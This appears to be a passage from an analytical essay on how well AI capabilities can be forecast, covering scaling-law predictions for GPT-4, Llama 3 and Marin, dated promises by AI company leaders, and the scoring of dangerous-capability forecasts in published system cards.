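Loss suits this method because it averages over a huge number of predictions, so most of the random variation cancels out. But knowing that loss fell from 1.32 to 1.20 isn't enough to determine whether the model can write a working program.

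### GPT-4's coding

OpenAI therefore made a second set of forecasts, for a collection of Python programming problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The company fitted

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over problems, log is the natural logarithm, and α and k are positive constants. If a model always solves a problem, the logarithm is zero. The lower the pass rate, the larger the quantity on the left, so it falls towards zero as models improve.

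Suppose a small model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute has a value of 2.0. Its typical pass rate is e^(−2.0), or about 14%. If k is 0.2, multiplying the compute by 1,000 multiplies the value by 1,000^(−0.2), which is about 0.25. The large model should then have a value of 0.50 and a typical pass rate of about 61%. Small errors in k shift that forecast by about six points:

| k | Value at full scale | Typical pass rate |
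|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.23 | 0.41 | 66% |

The typical pass rate here is a geometric mean, while companies usually advertise an ordinary average. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has the same geometric mean as one that solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but their ordinary averages are 30% and 50%. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0% is an ordinary average, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast.

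The formula also fails for a problem that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A pass rate slightly above zero is hard to measure too, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 100 attempts in a row about 90% of the time. OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every small model could solve at least once, given enough attempts, and left out the 15 hardest. This made statistical sense, but it removed the problems that GPT-4 was most likely to solve when smaller models couldn't, which would be a serious omission in a forecast of a dangerous ability.

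OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty, using the smaller models' results. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began and models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It reported that the forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

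That miss may have been small in practice. If a developer forecasts a 98% pass rate and the model achieves 95%, a user would hardly notice the difference, but the value in the formula is 0.05 instead of 0.02, two and a half times the forecast.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI published a graph for only the third-easiest group and gave no numerical errors for any of them. It withheld GPT-4's size, compute, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can't repeat the loss forecast either, because it was tested on the company's private code. OpenAI also didn't say where it had registered the forecasts or list every ability it had tried to predict, so readers can't rule out unreported failures, as with DeepMind's secret StarCraft matches. The company did disclose the missing problems and the disappointing group, which counts in its favour, but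 readers can't calculate a score from its report.

### Hindsight neglect

Some abilities don't follow a steady trend. OpenAI gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. For example, a person might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. Taking the bet was wrong because it loses $89 on average, but a model that judges by the result will answer that it was right.

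OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models answer at random, larger ones rely on the usual link between good results and good decisions, and still larger ones calculate the odds. Accuracy would then fall before it rose. A curve fitted to the first two stages would slope downwards, and more data from models of those sizes would not reveal the third stage.

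OpenAI did not report a forecast for this task, so the result isn't a missed forecast. But anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have got the direction of the change wrong and underestimated GPT-4.

### An outsider's attempt

In February 2023, about a month before GPT-4's release, an outsider used public information to forecast its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The forecaster guessed how much compute OpenAI had used and applied a published scaling law to convert that guess to a loss. The forecaster then used the relation between loss and MMLU score in earlier models to predict a score of 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

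The forecaster called this fairly accurate because the miss was only about 8% of GPT-4's score. A critic replied that the forecast implied 20.6 wrong answers per 100, about 50% more than GPT-4's 13.6. Comparing error rates is better near the top of a scale, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. Still, the forecast was closer than assuming that GPT-4 would only match the previous record of 75.2%.

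The forecast missed partly because the forecaster assumed GPT-4 used about a quarter as much compute as a later estimate suggests. OpenAI knew the true figure but didn't publish its own MMLU forecast, so we can't tell how much its inside information would have improved the prediction.

### Llama 3 and the two-step method

Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, the family of models it released in 2024. Its paper on the family describes a forecast for ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. Meta trained small models and measured how the probability they gave to correct answers rose with compute. It then used those models and the older Llama 2 family to relate that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast was slightly too low for the largest Llama 3 model, which used several thousand times as much compute as any of the small ones. Meta published the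 forecast and the result together, so outsiders can't verify that the forecast came first.

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, predicted its Delphi models' test scores in two steps. According to the model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the scores stay close to chance when training uses fewer than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even while the probabilities the models give to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore predicted the probabilities first, then converted them to scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models.

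With an S-shaped curve, an error in the first step changes the forecast more in the middle of the curve than at the ends. On a standard curve of this type, an error of half a unit can raise a forecast from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97%. A developer will therefore have the most trouble forecasting the performance of a model that is just beginning to master a task.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

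A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. If it gives each wrong answer 20%, it will choose correctly. If it gives one wrong answer 45% and splits the remaining 15% between the other two, it will choose the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster has to predict how the larger model will divide probability among the wrong answers as well as how much it will give the correct one.

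Models with almost the same loss can also differ substantially on tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence for this and a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores rise steadily with scale on some tasks but level off or fall on others. A developer who tries many tests will therefore find a few whose scores fit a curve well, either by chance or because those scores follow a regular trend, so registering the choice of tests beforehand matters as much as registering the predicted scores.

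Averaging over many tasks makes performance easier to predict. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, the research group Epoch AI found that overall scores on two large collections of tasks were moderately predictable from compute, and that scores on individual tasks were less so. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted a model's average error over a set of tasks from experiments that took 20 times less compute. If forecasts for each of 57 subjects are typically off by ten points, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the forecast of the average is typically off by only about 1.3 points. An error that affects every subject, such as a wrong guess about compute, doesn't cancel out. The average is also little use to someone who wants to know about one subject.

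### Better methods

Researchers have recently improved on these forecasts in several ways. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) fitted test scores directly to compute, without first predicting the loss. They found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well if the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed. They predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those in the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

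*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network trained on the training histories of public models. Its predictions on 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves. It uses a model's scores from earlier in training, so it is more useful for monitoring a training run than for deciding whether to start one.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for when small models score almost nothing. The method makes tests easier by giving the models hints. In one version, a model sees the first part of a worked solution before it answers. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model influences each word of the answer.

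The researchers then fitted accuracy to compute and hints together. Leaving out adjustments for a minimum and maximum score, their formula is

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the compute, H is the size of the hint, and the β's are constants. Hints and compute are interchangeable in this formula, since either can raise z by the same amount. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to z, revealing a whole solution would add 10, and the smallest model without help has a z of −6:

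| Model | No hint | 30% of the solution | 50% of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 times the compute | 1.8% | 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 times the compute | 50% (forecast) | | |

Without hints, the first two models' scores would be hard to distinguish from zero on a short test. With hints, the developer can see that the larger model needs only 30% of the solution to do as well as the smaller one does with 50%. A tenfold increase in compute therefore helps as much as revealing another 20% of the solution. The smallest model's hinted scores also show how much its performance falls as the hint shrinks, which gives the estimate of z = −6 with no hint. Three tenfold increases in compute add 6, which brings z to zero and the forecast to 50%.

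Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The version with a stronger helper used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Its prediction was within three points of the actual score, 25.9%. A scaling law fitted to the small models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with a tenth of the large model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and tests, including competition mathematics and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

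These tests used existing models, with the largest ones held back, so they aren't developer forecasts. The main comparison also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero on the original test, because forecasting zero would have been trivial. A real forecaster can't leave those cases out, because they don't know whether the next model will score zero. The first two kinds of hint also require a correct solution to each problem, which is available for a mathematics test but not for much open-ended work.

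### Forecasts published before the result

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before training later large models and hoped others would do the same. Marin, whose engineers work for the non-profit Open Athena, publishes a forecast of the loss before each big training run and lets anyone watch the loss as training proceeds.

Marin reports that its forecast for the largest Delphi model came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the model itself. In spring 2026 the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a larger model with 129 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), as Marin's co-founder Percy Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1% of the forecast.

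A 1% error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the invented curve above, the full-size model has a loss of 1.20, of which only 0.20 is above the floor, so lowering the total by 1% would take almost twice the compute. Lowering it by 0.2% would take about 13% more. If Marin's real curves have a similar shape, the Delphi forecast, with its 0.2% error, is much more impressive than the other forecast.

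Marin forecast the Delphi model's loss to within 0.2%, but an ordinary scaling law underestimated the same model's mathematics score by 12 or 13 points. Hall's statement that "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a run starts is therefore a fair description of the loss, but much less true of the model's abilities.

Marin's biggest forecast so far is for a model with 535 billion parameters. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena announced that the team had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, another kind of loss, which measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller and called it a lower bound on performance because they intended to keep improving the model during training.

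That wording makes the forecast harder to score. A result worse than the bound would be a miss, but a much better one could mean either that the improvements worked or that the original curve was too pessimistic. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the team updated the mix of training data and twice increased the length of text the model could handle before training ended on 5 November 2026. Publishing a revised forecast at each change would separate the two explanations.

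Marin also made its models easier to forecast by keeping each design close to earlier ones. Dial, who led the design, explained that any big departure from the two previous designs would have lost the evidence that training would go smoothly, so it needed a large advantage to be worthwhile. Even small changes can cause trouble. In one test, the biggest jump in a measure of how strongly training was pushing to change part of the model was about six times the typical value. Raising one setting by 20% increased the jump to about 60 times the typical value, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team fixed the problem before the big run. Marin's good record is therefore evidence about developers who repeat a recipe they have tested, and a company that changes its recipe with every model should expect larger forecasting errors.

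Commercial developers have less reason to publish such forecasts, because a miss is embarrassing and a precise curve may help competitors, but some still do. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) projects the company's loss curve beyond its largest run. Outsiders can check the projection if Magic trains a larger model with the same recipe and publishes its loss on the same texts.

### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

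All these scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023, predicting the results of pretraining was most of what a forecaster needed to do. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after further training on human feedback.

Developers now put much more effort into later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a recipe that produces "long, log-linear performance improvement". In a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If a hypothetical model scored 40% after 100 units of training and 50% after 1,000, its developer would forecast 60% after 10,000. The trend must eventually flatten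 because no score can exceed 100%.

A developer can use such a curve once reinforcement learning is under way, but would prefer a forecast before pretraining begins. That requires assuming that small and large models improve in similar ways during reinforcement learning. There is good reason to doubt this, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, so reinforcement learning might do nothing for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Problems that small models never solve therefore complicate this forecast, as they do forecasts of test scores.

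A model's performance also depends on how long it reasons before answering and which tools it can use. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 5% of attempts. If it can run each program, recognize a correct one and try again after a failure, it has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50, provided the attempts are independent. A forecast of 5% could be accurate for a single attempt but greatly understate what people can do with the model. The forecaster therefore has to specify how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and which tools it may use.

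Long tasks magnify errors in forecasts of how often a model gets each step right. If a model completes each step of a 50-step task correctly 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish the task 60.5% of the time. At 98% a step, it will finish only 36.4% of the time. An error of one point in the forecast for a step therefore becomes an error of about 24 points for the task.

Researchers have shown that GPT-4's performance on tasks requiring a series of actions could still be predicted from its results on simpler tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues also included models that had been through the later stages of training, but they compared only models of different sizes within the same family. Their comparison doesn't show how to forecast a model's performance when the developer has changed the reinforcement learning as well as the size.

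### Test scores and real work

A perfect forecast of a model's test scores may still be a poor forecast of how useful the model will be. Scores on one test don't even reliably predict scores on another. A developer who had forecast GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval exactly would still have known little about how the model would do on harder programming. OpenAI reported that it solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, but only 21 of 80 medium ones and three of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, was below the 5th percentile.

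Paid work differs from these tests in more than difficulty, because a test with short, checkable answers supplies the question and doesn't require the model to decide what is worth reporting. Suppose two models tie on such tests, but when an employer requests a research report, one picks out the important findings and the other buries them in a long list. The employer would much prefer the first model, but an accurate forecast of their test scores would have shown no difference between them.

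## Dated public promises by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies often promise that AI will do some kind of real work by a certain date, which is a broader claim than a scaling law's prediction of a test score. These promises are harder to score than their dates suggest, because many are targets rather than forecasts, and a company can influence whether it meets its own target.

A company can put more resources into meeting a target, so success tells outsiders more about how well it carries out its plans than about how well it foresees where the technology is heading. For example, doubling the number of people on a project might raise the chance of building a system by a certain date from 50% to 80%. A missed target is also ambiguous, because managers may set a date they expect to miss to make people work faster.

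The company that sets a target usually also decides what it means. Suppose a goal has three reasonable definitions, and the company has a 40% chance of meeting each one by the deadline. If it commits to one definition at the start, its chance of success is 40%. If it chooses after seeing the results, its chance rises to 78%, assuming the three outcomes are independent. In practice the outcomes tend to be correlated, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Often, only the company has the data needed to judge the result.

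### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI (2025) set out its research goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was "making plans around getting to quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, and that these would meaningfully accelerate its researchers. He added that the company might be "quite wrong" about its dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, and said the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

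On X, Altman also called the goal an "automated AI research intern" that would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and warned that "we may totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The next day, a reporter for The Information called this a "very specific prediction". The goal had a specific date, but neither man gave a probability of meeting it or a test that an outsider could use to check it.

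OpenAI then directed its work towards the goal. By March 2026 it had made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, as Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Pachocki later wrote, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research "with additional focus", but that automating AI research felt more urgent. OpenAI's success or failure therefore depended partly on its own choice of priorities.

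On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. The wording had changed along the way:

| Date | Term | What the system had to do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Pachocki | "quite capable AI research interns" | Meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers |
| October 2025, Altman on X | "automated AI research intern" | Run on hundreds of thousands of chips; no level of ability given |
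| March 2026, reported by Heaven | "autonomous AI research intern" | Handle tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026, OpenAI | "research intern" | Carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The standard of "a few days" was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it after seeing the final results. But the September version is easier to meet than the March one. "Autonomous" became "under human direction", and the word "including" means a system could qualify by completing only a small share of the longer tasks. OpenAI set no minimum success rate. The September definition also left out acceleration, the most important part of Pachocki's version, although OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the announcement that many of its staff felt that agents were speeding up research.

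### The evidence for the intern

The best-known number in the announcement was 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs with some independence. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI had measured time rather than output. A researcher who keeps four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays even if all four fail. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) also objected to treating the figure as a measure of output. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) interpreted the figure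 as a sign of how much work researchers were handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 of computing in early July to about $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. Willison guessed that in late July staff gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's position improved a good deal in the last six weeks before the deadline, and it would have been hard to forecast in October 2025 whether that model would arrive in July or November.

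Success rates are better evidence than running time. OpenAI had an AI system classify the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the rates considerably. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 20, and the other 40 are uncertain, the published rate is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

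The September rates also counted successes that needed human help, as most of those on the four-to-eight-hour tasks did. In November OpenAI published an update with a revised method, which counted only tasks that agents completed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
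|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

None of these tasks would take a person a few days, but the results allow a rough extrapolation. In October the success rate fell by about a quarter between tasks of around three hours and those of around six. If it kept falling by a quarter with each doubling, agents would finish about 20% of three-day tasks without help. The same calculation for March gives 4%. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, and the share that agents could finish with some help would be higher.

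OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March might partly reflect changes in what researchers asked agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a workload contained only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of it, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

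The November update also included a survey relevant to Pachocki's original wording. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This is decent evidence that agents were meaningfully accelerating their work, since researchers would be unlikely to answer this way about a tool that barely helped them. However, the question was hypothetical, and people who like a tool may exaggerate what they would give up for it.

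Before the announcement, OpenAI's Noam Brown had suggested a simpler test: whether he would choose a model over a human research intern. He told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 for most tasks. Most people would have this comparison in mind when they hear "intern", but because Brown works for OpenAI, an outsider would need to run it by giving the model and real interns the same assignments.

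Gear Live (2026) was less impressed, noting that the tasks were well-defined, a human was steering and the work lasted days rather than months. These limits make the milestone more modest, but human interns have much the same ones. Tests of public models by the independent evaluator METR also support the general direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

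OpenAI probably met the target as it defined it in September. There is much weaker evidence that it had a system that could usually finish a three-day project a researcher gave it. In November, OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

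The first half of Amodei's statement is a forecast with a date and a number. He didn't say whose code he meant, but he probably meant code in general, since he was talking about the world and about programming as a field. The second half is much weaker because of the word "may". Someone who thinks an event has a 15% chance can truthfully say that it may happen. Many people later quoted Amodei as if he had said that it would.

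Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. In September 2025, at the end of the forecast's six-month window, he said that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

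Reading the statement this way also makes it more like a target, because Amodei has little influence over how the world's programmers write code, but Anthropic can encourage its own engineers to use Claude for as much of their work as possible.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* a little over seven months after the prediction. Drawing on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into a shared body of code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The estimate is only approximate because outsiders can't check the private conversations, but Amodei's own answer to Benioff fits it better than "absolutely true" does.

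AI can write 90% of the code on a few teams while writing far less across the whole company. If those teams produce a fifth of the company's code and AI writes 40% of the rest, the company-wide share is 50%.

The answer also depends on what counts as code. Engineers write many short scripts that they run once and throw away, and AI is especially useful for those. If a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and also has AI write 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts, then AI has written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. Redwood thought that counting every useful script would bring AI's share of Anthropic's code closer to 90% than to 50%, but that most people wouldn't understand Amodei's claim that way.

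Redwood was more troubled by the defence than by the miss. It argued that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI progress look fast and its own predictions look right, yet wants the public to trust it about the dangers of AI. Redwood was more willing to believe precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, because more people check them before publication. This seems right, since a chief executive answering questions on stage may have only a vague idea of the number, and the interviewer is unlikely to ask how the company counted.

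### How late the 90% came

Redwood treated the three-to-six-month range as a forecast with a midpoint of about four and a half months, and guessed that this implied a 65% chance of success within six months. At 65%, the failed prediction gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Redwood also estimated that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true after nine to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026.

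For code in general, the evidence at twelve months is indirect but fairly strong. OpenAI reported that at the start of 2026 its median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts", and a chart Willison reproduced shows spending of only about $50 a day even in April. People at a leading AI company had unusually good access to the tools and strong reasons to use them. If their use was modest, AI is very unlikely to have been writing 90% of the world's code by March 2026, let alone essentially all of it.

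AI use has grown enormously since then. EconoTimes reported that by October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of agent computing a day, although some of the increase came from more expensive models. If anything similar happened at Anthropic, AI very probably now writes more than 90% of the code merged there. The table gives a rough estimate for each reading of the forecast, measured from the end of the six-month window in September 2025.

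| Whose code, and which | When AI reached 90% | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic, merged code | By October 2025 | A month at most |
| All of Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly by October 2025 | Perhaps a month, but hard to measure |
| All of Anthropic, merged code | December 2025 to June 2026, on Redwood's estimate | 3 to 9 months |
| Code in general | After March 2026, if at all | More than 6 months |

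If Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic, the third row is the fairest basis for judging it. A delay of three to nine months is large for a forecast of three to six months, but small compared with the chess forecasts, which were off by several years. Assuming that AI would still be writing a small share of Anthropic's code in 2026 would have been a worse mistake.

Even a correct forecast of this number would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that without taking any of the engineer's time, the week's work still takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Redwood guessed that the speed-up at 90% would be less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader replied that anything less than a fourfold speed-up would be surprising, since engineers at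 a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge. They disagree about how much of the extra code is worth having, which line counts don't measure.

### A promise from Tesla and a guess about Go

Elon Musk's prediction for Tesla, whose cars use neural networks to drive, was much further off. At an event for investors in April 2019, Musk said that "next year for sure" the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road. It had none at the end of 2020. Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in June 2025, four and a half years after the deadline, with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

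Musk had nearly all the advantages of someone setting a target, since Tesla controlled the cars, the software and the budget, and he could decide what to call a robotaxi. He still missed the target because the cars had to handle rare situations on real roads, and more effort didn't solve that problem on schedule. Redefining the goal wouldn't have persuaded many people, because the public could see that the streets weren't full of driverless Teslas.

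Developers sometimes predict that a milestone will take longer than it does. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired that a computer might beat the best human players in "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom had helped invent the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used, but he didn't know how much it would improve when a different team combined it with neural networks.

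Coulom was guessing about a whole field, and he could not time its progress to match his 2024 date or redefine what beating a champion meant. His mistaken forecast is therefore a better test of foresight than OpenAI's success with the research intern. It also shows why expertise in one method can make a developer too cautious. Progress on Crazy Stone was a reasonable guide to the future of similar programs, but not to a program that added a new technique.

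### Dates still to come

Several prominent claims remain open in December 2026:

| Source | Claim | Deadline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected, no probability |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" |
| Jakub Pachocki, October 2025 | AI smarter than people in many important ways | Within a decade | "Possible" |

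In recommendations to the US government, Anthropic predicted when powerful AI would arrive, and that period has already begun. The company described powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, among other abilities. A model might do so in mathematics but not in biology, so whether the prediction came true could depend on how one interprets "most". In 2025 Redwood worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit that its prediction was wrong, and urged it to make forecasts for the next three to twelve months that outsiders could check, such as which software tasks AI would be able to do alone.

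Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the only one of the four to have given a probability, a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028. Legg defines Minimal AGI as a system that can at least do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Digg reported the estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) and noted that it was provisional. The forecast will score 0.12 if the system exists by the end of 2027 and 0.42 if it doesn't. Legg has less room than OpenAI to redefine success later, though people will argue about what a typical person can do.

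OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was making "strong progress" towards the automated researcher. Altman had said in 2025 that the company would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. At least two definitions have appeared so far. Pachocki described a system that could autonomously deliver larger research projects, while Kahn understood it as one that could also set its own research questions. A system that excels only at projects people assign to it would meet Pachocki's definition but not Kahn's. OpenAI could settle the definition long before March 2028 by choosing a set of projects, stating how many the system must complete and how much help it may have, and letting someone else judge the results.

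## Forecasts that a model will reach a dangerous level of ability

AI companies also forecast when their models will become dangerous. As with OpenAI's research intern forecast, the company that makes the forecast usually decides whether it has come true. But while a company gets good publicity for announcing a useful milestone, it has to add safeguards and may have to delay a release if it announces a dangerous ability.

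OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. Anthropic's policy used numbered levels of safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic's models were at the second level, and the third, ASL-3, was for models with more dangerous abilities.

### From test scores to a forecast

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat. No company can test this directly, so OpenAI looks for skills that a novice would lack. It thinks practical laboratory work is one of the main obstacles, and it tests whether models can find mistakes in harmless experiments. For each test it sets a warning score, usually based on how well human experts did.

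The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

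OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that it doesn't underestimate the knowledge of a model trained to refuse dangerous questions. The result of the practical knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions, depends on this choice. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If it had guessed on those 16, it would have got about four right and scored 70%, below the warning score. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have scored 86%. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, but it depends on how the model would have answered the questions it refused.

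Companies run these tests during training as well as at the end. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes tests on six versions of that model, which the company released in February 2025. Anthropic based its decision on the highest score any version achieved. It also ran trials in which people attempted practice tasks with the model's help. One team wrote up the results, another criticized the report, and outside experts gave their views. The chief executive and the official responsible for the safety policy then made the decision.

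To forecast the next model's abilities, a company has to judge how quickly the results are improving and whether another step will take them past the threshold. Neither company gave a formula or a probability for the forecasts below. OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that even its assessments of existing models rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. A forecast requires those assumptions and also a guess about future progress.

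### Two forecasts about biology

Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from needing ASL-3 safeguards. But the model had given people some help on practice tasks, and Anthropic saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

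Anthropic had forecast a "substantial probability" that its next model would need safeguards, not that the model would have a dangerous ability, so its decision about Opus 4 makes the forecast correct in its own terms. The forecast was specific about the model, but "substantial probability" is too vague to score precisely. If Anthropic meant 70%, the Brier score is 0.09, but if it meant 30%, the score is 0.49.

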